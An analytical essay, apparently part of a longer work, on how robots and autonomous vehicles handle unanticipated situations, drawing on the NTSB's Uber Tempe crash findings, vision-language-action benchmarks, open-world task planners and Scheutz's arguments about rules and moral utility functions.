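A developer can fix one side of the trade in advance. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that finds, with high probability, at least a chosen share of the new kinds. It needs a clean set of examples from the known classes, an unlabelled set that also contains some new kinds, and an upper limit on how common the new kinds are in that second set. The Good-Turing estimate could help supply this limit if the robot's log is reliable. But the method does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms,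 so a developer who insists on catching nearly every new kind may have to accept many false alarms.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

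The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
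|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
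| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Radar detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared. The woman walked steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds, but with each label change the software lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

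Uber's software had a label, "other", for objects that fitted none of its classes, and it used this label several times. But the designers had given "other" objects no goal, and the software treated them as stationary unless they were directly in the car's path. Better detection of unknown objects would therefore not have helped much here.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that the software also did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it did not do in Tempe.

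#### The delayed braking

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer round the woman. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

The worry was reasonable, since needless sudden braking can cause a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars while the software was driving. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, so they do not show that the delay was justified.

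After that second, if the strongest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. It would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the lost second was not the biggest problem. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the car had started to brake at once, within that limit, it would still have struck the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have struck her at a little over 20 mph, which is much more survivable. The software had also taken 4.4 seconds from the first detection to register an emergency. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped short of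 her by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of that detection.

#### Was the pedestrian unanticipated?

A pedestrian pushing a bicycle is a familiar sight, and people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing midblock, and their training covered it. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk when testing in a city.

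So Uber had trained its operators to expect such pedestrians but had not designed its software to handle them. The crossing was unanticipated only in the broad sense that the robot's design made no provision for it. That is enough for Scheutz's argument, and the robot's inadequate decision had a fatal result. But the crash is poor evidence that designers face hazards nobody could have foreseen.

It also shows that a general rule might have helped. Software that predicted moving objects would keep moving would not have needed the right label to detect the danger. Uber made this change after the crash by having the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. It also made the software allow for jaywalking, removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that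 it would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different unexpected situation.

The car already had a simpler system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

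#### The failure of supervision

The operator's failure to brake has a separate explanation. Her phone had been streaming a video throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the time looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the force of the impact.

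The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

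This finding of probable cause explains why the collision happened, and an attentive operator might well have prevented it. But the software would still have made the same bad predictions. For Scheutz's argument, those predictions and the late response are the inadequate decisions, and the supervision determined how much harm they did.

However, the two failures were partly connected. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the car didn't warn her when the one-second delay began. The car was also a prototype under test, so its faults show what designers can leave out, but we can't use them to estimate how often a finished robotaxi will fail in the same way.

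### Robots that have no list of objects

Many recent robots do not depend on a fixed list of classes. Some use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has learned from large collections of images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots. The trained model may contain useful general knowledge about objects that never appeared in the robot recordings.

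A model that turns images directly into movements has no separate labelling step, so it cannot label a trolley a bicycle and pass the error on to a planner. But it also has no built-in way to reject an image. It outputs a movement for any image it receives, just as softmax outputs probabilities for any input.

Researchers have tested these models on cases they call out of distribution, which can mean new kinds of object, new instances of a familiar kind, or familiar objects in a new arrangement. A model may handle one of these and fail at another, so a drop in its success rate means little unless we know what the researchers changed.

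#### New instances on a real robot

In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested four models on a two-armed robot that had to wipe a dish with a sponge, put a sponge into a pot, unzip a laptop bag and fold a pair of shorts. They collected 200 demonstrations of folding the shorts and 100 of each other task. They planned 50 trials of each task under each condition.

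Three of the models, π0, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT, follow verbal instructions and were pretrained on large collections of robot data. The fourth, ACT, is a specialist that takes no verbal instructions and learned each task from scratch. The table gives average success rates over the four tasks.

| Model | Familiar objects and positions | Familiar objects, new positions | New objects, new positions |
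|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

ACT succeeded at wiping familiar dishes 86% of the time. This fell to 36% when the researchers moved the dish and sponge, and to 12% when they also used a new dish and sponge. On average, most of the drop in ACT's success rate came from moving objects it had already handled.

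π0 held up far better. It kept about four-fifths of its original success rate when both the objects and their positions were new. It still wiped an unfamiliar dish in 81% of trials, against 87% for the familiar dish. This is good evidence against the idea that a robot must fail whenever it meets an object missing from its training for a task.

Most of the new objects were new instances of familiar kinds, such as another dish or another bag. One object, a toy doughnut, was closer to a new kind. It replaced the sponge that the robot had learned to put into the pot, and π0 succeeded more than half the time. But the model's earlier training may well have included pictures of doughnuts, in which case the toy was new to the task but not to the model.

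Performance also varied between tasks, and on the laptop bag π0 fell from 67% to 37%. Earlier training on other robots doesn't fully explain π0's success either, because RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT also had it and performed badly even with familiar objects. The comparison isn't quite even, because π0 learned each task separately while the other two models learned all the tasks together.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Each success in 50 trials adds two percentage points, so an odd-numbered percentage such as 87% cannot come from exactly 50 trials. Even with 50 trials, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is far too small to explain the gap between π0 and ACT, but some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

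Zhang and colleagues also examined 180 failures from the real robot and a simulation. A badly aligned gripper before or during the grasp caused 32% of them, the largest share. Releasing or placing an object wrongly caused another 18%, and errors that built up during a movement caused 15%. In 10%, the robot followed the wrong instruction, as when one told to put the sponge in the pot began cleaning the dish. The robots often went to the right object and missed it by less than a centimetre. Such robots may have less trouble recognising an unfamiliar object than picking it up.

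#### New arrangements in a simulated home

Robots also make many mistakes with things they know. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the two leading entries in a competition for simulated household robots. The competition had 50 tasks, including making popcorn and putting shoes on a rack, with ten trials of each. Only the starting positions of the robot and objects changed between trials of a task, so despite its title, the study tests new arrangements, not new kinds or instances of objects.

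Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the winning model and sorted its failures into ten categories. Most often, the robot failed to grasp an object. It also placed objects badly, mishandled them, failed at skills such as opening things, bumped into furniture and got lost. In other trials it stopped partway, confused one object with another or did things in the wrong order. Sometimes it mixed up two tasks, putting a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

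When Rasouli and colleagues reran the published model with the official settings, their scores on three tasks each differed from the posted scores by more than 27%. They suspected that slight variations in the simulator's lighting, shadows or object appearance were partly responsible. If such small differences can change the outcome, a single test gives little assurance of how a robot will perform, even in a familiar room.

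The competition scores a robot by the share of a task's goals it has met by the end, regardless of what happened on the way. A robot that has to put three appliances in a cabinet and shut the door scores 0.75 if it leaves only the door open, even if it dropped the mixer first. To account for safety, Rasouli and colleagues proposed a measure that gives no credit for an object the robot has dropped, mishandled or left tipped over when it should stand upright. By this measure, the attempt with the dropped mixer scores 0.50.

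On 20 tasks of moderate difficulty, the adjustment reduced the winner's average score from 0.256 to 0.239, and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. These small reductions are weak evidence of safety, because both models often failed before they could break anything, and a robot that drops an object and then fails the goal anyway loses no further points. The winner averaged about one violation every two trials with the objects it was meant to move, and about one every three trials with other objects it used, such as a chopping board.

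These failures make tests of novelty harder to interpret. A robot that fails at three-quarters of its goals with familiar objects will also fail often with unfamiliar ones, but the unfamiliarity may not be the cause. Supporting Scheutz's argument requires evidence that robots do worse when they meet something unanticipated, and a measure of how much worse.

#### New kinds, mixed with other changes

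In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models in simulation under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. They used a standard set of robot training tasks, common to all the models, as the reference for what was familiar. They built 270 test scenarios and ran each model 50 times on each. Some scenarios kept to the structures and layouts of the reference tasks, while others introduced kinds of object, layouts, instructions or combinations of tasks that the reference did not cover.

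The average success rate was 32.9% under the familiar conditions and 7.2% under the unfamiliar ones. The best model, π0.5, a successor to π0, fell from 64.1% to 45.5%. These overall figures combine new kinds with several other changes, so they don't measure success with new kinds alone.

The study comes closest to isolating them in a group of scenarios on visual perception, which vary the category, shape and texture of objects and add similar-looking ones. Here the average success rate fell from 45.0% to 8.3%. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT both succeeded 71.3% of the time under familiar conditions, but under unfamiliar conditions π0.5 succeeded 49.1% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT only 3.6%. A developer who tested only familiar conditions would have missed this difference.

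These numbers also give a rough estimate of *r*, the chance that a robot chooses inadequately once it has met something unanticipated. In the visual perception scenarios, π0.5 failed about 51% of the time under unfamiliar conditions and about 29% under familiar ones. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for only about 22 percentage points, assuming the unfamiliar scenarios were no harder in other ways. A failure here means not completing a task within a time limit, and most such failures would hurt nobody.

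The effect of unfamiliarity depended on what was unfamiliar. On tasks about the positions of objects, π0.5 scored almost the same under familiar conditions (47.9%) as under unfamiliar ones (47.1%). On tasks that combined several skills in a long sequence, its score fell from 55.4% to 22.0%, and nine of the 12 models never succeeded.

Xiao and colleagues also disturbed otherwise unchanged tasks, for example by shifting the camera image, enlarging the target object or adding errors to the robot's movements. They scored each model by how much of its undisturbed performance it kept, with 100 meaning no loss. The average was 16.5 for one type of disturbance, 8.5 for two types combined and 2.9 for three. This fits the earlier point that familiar changes can be difficult in combination. But the researchers chose combinations that badly affected two of the strongest models, so the scores don't measure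 how a robot would perform under typical disturbances.

More training fixed many of the failures the researchers had found. They identified 27 scenarios in which every model had failed in its initial trials, set six aside for testing, and trained π0.5 on about 5,200 successful demonstrations based on the other 21. Its success rate on the six rose by 72.4 percentage points. Six scenarios are too few to predict how well this would work elsewhere, and they came from the same set of known failures as the training scenarios. Still, the gain suggests that π0.5 could learn to do much of what it had failed at, once someone had found the weakness and recorded suitable demonstrations.

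## Planning with an incomplete model of the world

A robot that recognises everything in front of it can still make a bad decision, because it must also work out what to do. For tasks with several steps, many robots use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner can use only the objects, facts and actions in the robot's model, so the plan can't account for anything the model lacks.

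### How a planner searches

*Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a household robot that has to serve water. The robot's designers write one description of its actions and another of the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what becomes true afterwards). To fill a cup, for example, the robot must be holding an empty cup at a running tap, and afterwards the cup is full. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, where each action's preconditions are true by the time the robot performs it. It finds seven steps: find the cup, find the tap, turn it on, grasp the cup, fill it, carry it to the dining room and put it on the table.

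Most planners make the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever the model does not record is false or does not exist. If the model has no way to represent dirt, the planner will fill a dirty cup. If the only listed cup is broken, the planner will find no solution, even if there is an unlisted bowl on the next shelf.

Assuming that the model is complete can also lead a robot to treat an unmet goal as met. Suppose the goal is to report every injured person in a building, and the model lists no people. The robot then has no listed person to report, so the goal counts as already met and the shortest plan is to do nothing.

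Some details can be left out of a robot's model of the world without harm. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can ignore the height of a lamp. But designers have to decide what to leave out before they know every situation in which it might matter.

### Three tempting shortcuts

Scheutz supports the claim that the world is open by citing a paper he co-wrote about a rescue robot, *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010). He and his colleagues wanted to use an existing closed-world planner in a building whose contents nobody had listed. The robot starts at one end of a long hallway and must deliver supplies to the other end by a deadline. During the mission, a human commander tells it by radio that there may be injured people in the rooms off the hallway, and that it should report where they are. Neither the commander nor the robot has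 any record of how many injured people there are.

If the designers kept the closed-world assumption and had the robot make a new plan whenever it discovered something, the planner would have no reason to send the robot into a room, because the model lists no victims there. Talamadupula and colleagues warn that this approach leads to constant replanning and can produce plans far worse than the best available.

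Another idea is to close the world first, by having the robot sense everything before it plans. This fails because the robot has no way to tell when it has finished. Someone has to tell it what to look for, because a command to "sense everything" isn't enough.

The planner could also prepare a branch of the plan for every contingency. Suppose a hallway has ten places where there might be a door, and each place has either no door, a door to an empty room or a door to a room with one victim. There are 3^10, or 59,049, possible hallways, even if the designers know the maximum number of doors and victims and nothing else in the building matters. Planning for every contingency is impractical even when the possibilities are limited, according to Talamadupula and colleagues, and in an open world the number and types of objects are unknown.

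### Goals about people nobody has listed

Their solution was a new kind of instruction, which they called an open world quantified goal. It tells the planner what sort of object might turn up, where to look for it and what to do if the robot finds one. It has five parts:

| Part | What it specifies | In the rescue example |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | The type of thing to go through one by one | A zone, such as a room |
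| *S* | The type of object to sense for | A human |
| *P* | The closure condition, which ends the search | The robot has looked for a human in this zone |
| *C* | Facts the planner assumes about the object | The human is injured and is in this zone |
| *G* | The goal, with any reward | Report the human; optional, worth 100 units |

When the robot detects a doorway, the system adds a room to the model, on the rule that a door implies a room. The planner then adds a placeholder person to that room, marks the person as injured, and sets the goal of reporting them. Ordinary closed-world search can now run because the model contains a victim for the robot to visit.

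The plan stops at the action that satisfies the closure condition, in this case looking around the room. Once the robot has looked, the planner deletes the placeholder along with its assumed facts and goal. If a real injured person is there, the robot can report them. If not, it makes a new plan and moves on. Without a closure condition, the planner could send the robot back to search the same room repeatedly.

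With this method, the planner assumes that a room may contain objects it doesn't know about until the robot looks inside, and then assumes that it knows everything in the room. Talamadupula and colleagues call this closure condition optimistic because it requires only a single look. If the robot's sensors miss a victim lying behind a desk, the planner still treats the room as fully searched.

The placeholder is also optimistic. Suppose that a robot gains 100 units for reporting a victim and loses 30 for searching a room, and that the room has a chance *v* of containing a victim. The expected gain from a search is 100*v* − 30, so searching is worthwhile only if *v* is above 30%. Talamadupula and colleagues give a general version of this calculation, in which the planner chooses the set of things to check that maximises the expected net benefit minus the units lost by checking. They judged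 it impractical because it needs probabilities that may be unavailable and a separate best plan for each possible outcome. Their planner in effect sets *v* to 1, so it would search a room with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a victim as readily as one where somebody was calling for help.

### The hallway experiment

The method was tested on a wheeled robot in a hallway with three rooms. The first room contained a green box representing an injured person, the second contained a blue box representing a healthy person, and the third was empty.

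The researchers varied four things, each with two settings, which gave 16 conditions. The deadline for reaching the end of the hallway was 100 or 200 time units. Actions either had a cost or did not, reporting a victim either earned a reward or did not, and the reporting goal was either optional or compulsory. Delivering the supplies on time was always compulsory.

| Reporting goal | Deadline of 100 | Deadline of 200 |
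|---|---|---|
| Optional, with a reward | Searched the first room, reported the green box, skipped the other rooms | Searched all three rooms |
| Optional, without a reward | Skipped every room | Skipped every room |
| Compulsory, with or without a reward | Searched the first room and reported the green box, then had no feasible plan | Searched all three rooms |

The robot skipped every room when reporting was optional and earned nothing. The planner maximises rewards minus costs, and searching could not increase that total, even when it had no cost and there was plenty of time. The robot passed an injured "person" because of how the researchers had set the goal, not because its model was incomplete.

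In the runs that ended without a feasible plan, the short deadline left the robot time to search only one room. It searched the first and reported the green box. When it reached the second doorway, the planner added another placeholder victim, which the robot then had to report. It could not do this and still deliver the supplies on time, so no plan satisfied every compulsory goal.

The robot had already reported the only victim in the building, so it could have gone straight to the end of the hallway and met both of its real goals. Instead, its planner treated the mission as impossible because its model included a victim in the second room who didn't exist. A closed-world planner would have made the opposite error and overlooked victims who did exist.

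Making the goal optional avoids the deadlock, since the planner can drop a report it has no time for. However, it can also drop a report about a real person.

Talamadupula and colleagues included action costs to show that a robot searches less when sensing has a high cost, but their robot entered the same rooms with costs as without them. The costs were presumably too small compared with the reward.

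The experiment shows that the parts work together on a real robot. It is weaker evidence that this method is better than the shortcuts, because every run used placeholders and replanning, with no plain closed-world planner for comparison. Planning usually took less than a second, and in a separate test, having ten doors did not noticeably affect performance. The experiment left out the difficulty of telling injured people from healthy ones, which a real rescue robot would face in every room.

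### New victims, but no new kinds

The robot can handle any number of injured people nobody has listed, in rooms nobody has mapped. But each person is a new instance of the type "human", which the designers supplied along with the property "injured" and the goal of reporting. *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, a shorter paper by Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues about the same experiment, says that a "domain expert" provides the details of what new objects the robot may encounter.

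Suppose the first room also contains a leaking gas cylinder. The planner has no placeholder for gas cylinders and no goal about them. It probably won't receive any information about the cylinder, because the robot passes on only the types of object on a list, such as doorways and boxes. Talamadupula and colleagues explain that limited computing resources make it impossible to watch for everything. So the robot could search the room, report the victim and leave without any part of the system detecting a problem.

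The rule that a door implies a room is incomplete in a similar way. In a partly collapsed building, the only way into a room may be a hole in the wall. A robot that adds a room to its model only when it detects a doorway would miss that room and never look for anyone inside.

### Assumptions with probabilities

Later planners used less crude assumptions. In *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues describe a robot called Dora that searches an unfamiliar office building for a magazine. Dora's knowledge has three layers. The instance layer describes the parts of the building that Dora has explored. The default layer holds general knowledge, such as an 80% chance that a meeting room contains a magazine. The diagnostic layer holds ways actions can fail and ways to form new general knowledge.

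At the start, Dora's map contains neither a meeting room nor a magazine. The planner assumes that an unexplored opening leads to a meeting room (30% probability) and that this room contains a magazine (80%). The chance that both assumptions are true is 24%. After making these assumptions, the planner adds physical actions, such as moving to the opening and searching.

To choose between plans, it minimises

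(total cost of the actions) + (1 − *A*) × *R*,

where *A* is the chance that all the plan's assumptions hold and *R* is the reward for reaching the goal. The actions in Dora's plan cost 207. If *R* were 1,000, the plan's score would be 207 + 0.76 × 1,000, or 967. A plan whose actions cost 400 but whose assumptions had a 90% chance of holding would score 500, so the planner would prefer it. A planner that treated every assumption as certain would choose the cheaper actions.

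In this example, Dora searches a meeting room and then the office where it started, and finds no magazine. The planner then uses the diagnostic layer to construct an explanation: meeting rooms have containers, containers have magazines in them, there is a container in this room, and the magazine is in it. Dora looks for a person and asks whether each part is true. If the person says yes, Dora can update its general knowledge as well as its map, so the planner can consider containers from the start next time.

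This goes further than placeholder victims, because the robot can add a general fact that its designers left out. But the new fact relates kinds of things that they had already supplied, such as containers and meeting rooms. The explanation also comes only after the task has failed. That matters little when the robot is looking for a magazine, but it matters when the failure does harm that can't be undone, such as running over a cat.

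#### Sampling possible buildings

Kiesel, Burns and colleagues, in *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, took another approach to uncertainty. Their planner generates many possible versions of the building, all consistent with what the robot has seen so far. For each action the robot could take next, it solves an ordinary closed-world problem in every version. The score of the action is

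(cost of the action) + (average cost of the best plan afterwards, over all the versions).

The robot takes the action with the lowest score, observes the result and repeats the process. Kiesel and colleagues describe Talamadupula's method as a degenerate form of theirs that uses a single optimistic sample.

A planner can handle an enormous number of possibilities by sampling only some of them. Kiesel and colleagues count about 10^52 possible maps of a building with 100 locations, and about 10^13 ways to place ten victims on each map. Their planner used at most 256 samples, and its slowest decision in a typical run took 2.7 seconds.

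Simulations compared the sampling planner with a simple program that explored the building systematically until it had to return. The simple program did slightly better when victims were equally likely to be anywhere. When they were concentrated in one part of the building, the sampling planner found more of them because it drew its samples from that distribution. It would not have had this advantage if the distribution it expected had been wrong.

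They also ran it on a real robot, in a hallway with three simulated victims. The robot always returned before its deadline. With one minute, it found one victim in six of ten runs and none in the other four. With ten minutes, it found all three in only two or three of the ten runs (the paper's text and table give different counts).

The planner can plan only for things that the program generating the buildings might put in them. If that program creates corridors and victims but no gas cylinders, no number of samples will include a gas cylinder. Samples can also omit rare things that the program does generate. Something with a one-in-10,000 chance appears in a set of 256 samples only about 2.5% of the time, so the planner will usually choose as if it were impossible. Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable when an unlikely world strongly affects which action is best.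 They also assumed that the building stays the same while the robot explores it, so their model excludes a ceiling collapse during the rescue.

### Common sense from a language model

Designers can avoid writing all this knowledge themselves by using a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. Ding and colleagues did this for the household robot. Their system starts with a closed-world plan, then queries the language model about it. If a cup turns out to be dirty, the system asks whether it is suitable for a robot to fill a dirty cup with water. If the answer is no, it adds "the cup is not dirty" to the preconditions of filling and searches for a new plan. If it finds none, it asks about other objects in the room, such as whether it is suitable to fill a bowl. If the answer is yes, it adds bowls to the things the robot can fill.

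The system was tested on problems suggested by 112 people recruited online. They listed things that might go wrong in 12 household tasks, such as making coffee or washing a plate, and produced 1,085 valid suggestions, including broken glasses, dry taps and locked kitchen doors. In simulated trials, there was a 10% chance at each action that one of these situations would occur.

The system completed 67.8% of the tasks and dealt successfully with 36.9% of the situations. The closed-world planner completed 44.3% of the tasks but dealt with none of the situations, so it must have completed tasks only when nothing went wrong. The best alternative, which had the language model write the whole plan, completed 61.8% of the tasks and dealt with 30.1% of the situations.

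The remaining 63% were not all inadequate decisions. The robot could not restore power, unlock a door, or wash a glass without water. In such cases the best choice may be to report that there is no solution, which the system can do. Better language models would not remove these failures, though they should reduce others. The study used a version of GPT-3, which is weak by current standards. With an even weaker model, the system carried on and served water in the dirty cup.

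A robot like this can handle more of the open world than the rescue robot can, because it can take account of conditions and uses that its designers never wrote down but other people have written about. Its designers still supply its list of skills and its perception. In the simulation, the system received each situation as a stated fact, such as that a cup was dirty. If a robot's camera could not tell a dirty cup from a clean one, the language model would not receive that fact, and if the robot misrecognised an object, the model would answer a question about the wrong object.

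Ordinary people came up with all of the situations when asked. The situations count as unanticipated for the original planner, but the test doesn't measure how the system would handle one that nobody in the crowd imagined.

### Predicting the result before acting

A language model may identify that a can belongs in a basket but be unable to predict whether the gripper will hit the rim on the way. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) addresses this with a world model, here meaning a neural network that predicts video of what will happen if the robot makes a given movement.

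The planner first uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to propose actions for the scene, such as moving, rotating and grasping. The world model then generates a video of the likely result. If the video shows the can striking the rim of the basket, the vision-language model corrects the plan, for example by raising the gripper. The planner then generates videos of several slightly different movements, picks the movement with the best predicted outcome and carries it out.

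The most useful comparison is with a planner that used the same vision-language model and the same learned skills, but acted without predicting the results:

| Setting | Without prediction | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks joined into longer ones | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Familiar objects in new places | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 10.0% | 65.0% |

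The real-robot results come from only 40 trials, but the difference between 26 successes and 4 is too large to attribute to chance. The vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 1.7% of trials with objects in new places, and it often reached for where the object had been during training. In earlier tests, π0.5 coped well with unfamiliar positions, so a robot's ability to handle a new layout evidently depends on how much the layout differs from those in its training and on how its developers trained it.

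This planner does not need a written list of objects, so the closed-world assumption does not apply to it in the usual form. Its limits come from what the two networks have learned. If the world model was never trained on anything like a bag that splits when the robot lifts it, it may predict a video in which the bag stays whole, and the vision-language model would then approve the plan. The experiments do not show how often this would happen, because they tested new tasks and layouts with ordinary objects such as cans and cubes.

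Zhang, Huang and Du also designed the stages of planning by hand and gave the robot each task in words. They acknowledge that generating the videos takes time, which limits the method's use when the robot must respond quickly to something unexpected.

The system also had some experience with the new tasks before it was tested on them. The researchers trained the world model on 50 exploratory attempts in the same setting before the simulated tests, and used ten failed attempts to put a green can in the basket before the tests on the real robot. Failing with a can does little harm, but a robot that had to fail ten times before it could safely move a glass jug, or help a patient out of bed, would already have made the kind of decisions that Scheutz warned about.

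## Goals, rules and moral norms fixed in advance

A robot can recognise what is in front of it, have several workable plans and still choose badly because of the goals or rules its designers gave it. In one recall of driverless taxis, for example, the cars had detected a flooded road and driven on. Designers can try to prevent such choices by adding rules, writing better goals, or giving the robot moral norms to reason with.

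### Repairing a rule

Scheutz uses a sequence of repairs to show how hard it is to correct a robot's choices by adding rules. He assumes that the robot recognises its situation. The robot follows the rule "in situation *S*, do *A*", and *A* turns out to be morally wrong in *S*.

For example, a delivery robot might have a rule to push past anything soft that blocks its way. If a man collapsed in front of it in a narrow underpass, the robot could correctly identify him as a person lying on the ground and still push past him, as the rule requires.

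The designers respond by giving the robot a list of forbidden actions, including pushing people, to check before it acts. Next time, the robot stops and waits. Waiting is often harmless, but here the robot blocks the rest of the underpass and an ambulance crew can't get through. The designers then forbid waiting as well, so the robot reverses and hits a cyclist who has stopped behind it.

A more systematic repair is to have the robot find every action available in *S*, remove the forbidden ones and choose the remaining action with the highest utility, a number that represents how good an action is by the robot's own measure. This works as long as at least one action remains. If the robot can only push, wait or reverse, and the designers have forbidden all three, the rule selects no action and the robot waits, even though waiting is forbidden.

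As a last resort, the robot could ignore the list and take the action with the highest utility. But if the designers based its utility on delivery time and battery charge, it will push past the man, and the original problem remains. Scheutz also mentions the view that rights take precedence over utility. If killing a person is never acceptable, a robot should not weigh killing against other things, even when every option is forbidden.

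Each repair covers only a case that someone has already thought of. The sequence doesn't prove that rules must fail, because a designer who thought of the cyclist could make the robot look behind it before reversing, and in a fenced warehouse there might soon be nothing left to repair.

### A utility function with moral values

Scheutz next considers a more ambitious solution, a utility function that includes moral benefits and costs. It would evaluate the present situation, what led up to it and what might follow. He still sees several problems with this approach.

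A robot may not know whom an action will affect or how badly. It could look for more information, but doing so can also cause harm, for instance if a robot carrying injured people takes a detour to see what lies ahead. The robot would also need a way to decide when it has enough information to act.

Moral and practical considerations are also hard to combine. Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a severely wounded person and can either carry her to hospital or call for help and wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying her has a moral value of 60 and calling has one of 40, and that the robot subtracts a penalty for the energy it uses. If the penalty is 10 for carrying and 1 for calling, the robot carries her, by 50 to 39. If the penalty for each unit of energy triples, the robot calls and waits, by 37 to 30, even though her injuries are the same.

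Scheutz finds it intuitive that energy costs should not decide such a case, but leaves open how designers should ensure this. They could make moral values enormous compared with energy costs, but then the robot might drain its battery to spare someone a trivial annoyance. They could instead have the robot ignore energy costs only in emergencies, but they would then have to specify what counts as an emergency.

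Finally, the robot may have to act before it can finish the calculation. Designers can work out the answers beforehand if the robot does a limited job in a limited place, but not for situations they have not thought of.

### The boy and the parked car

In one of Scheutz's examples, a self-driving car is driving down a busy street when a boy runs out after his ball. The car detects him, determines that braking alone will not prevent a collision, and decides to swerve into a parked car. But someone is sitting in the parked car and will probably be killed if the self-driving car swerves, while the boy will probably be killed if it does not.

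Scheutz argues that simple rules and utility calculations will both fail in cases like this, because the car won't have suitable numbers for all the costs and benefits and can't get them in time. At 30 mph, a car covers ten metres in about three-quarters of a second.

His conclusion is too strong if the car does not yet know whether the parked car is occupied. Suppose either collision has an 80% chance of killing the person involved, and one in 20 parked cars is occupied. The expected number of deaths is then 0.8 if the car goes straight and 0.04 if it swerves. Swerving would still be better if the second figure were ten times higher, so a rough estimate is enough.

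Once the car's sensors show a person in the seat, the calculation rates the two options equally and no longer helps the car choose. People would also disagree about what to do, and Scheutz doesn't offer an answer. Since either choice may kill someone, a death would not by itself show that the car chose inadequately.

The car's more avoidable mistakes come before the dilemma. Children run after balls often enough that any designer could foresee it, and a car that slows down near children and parked cars may never face the dilemma. The car could also wrongly treat the parked car as empty. If its model contains no occupant and it makes the closed-world assumption, it will calculate that swerving harms no one.

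### Treating the written goal as evidence

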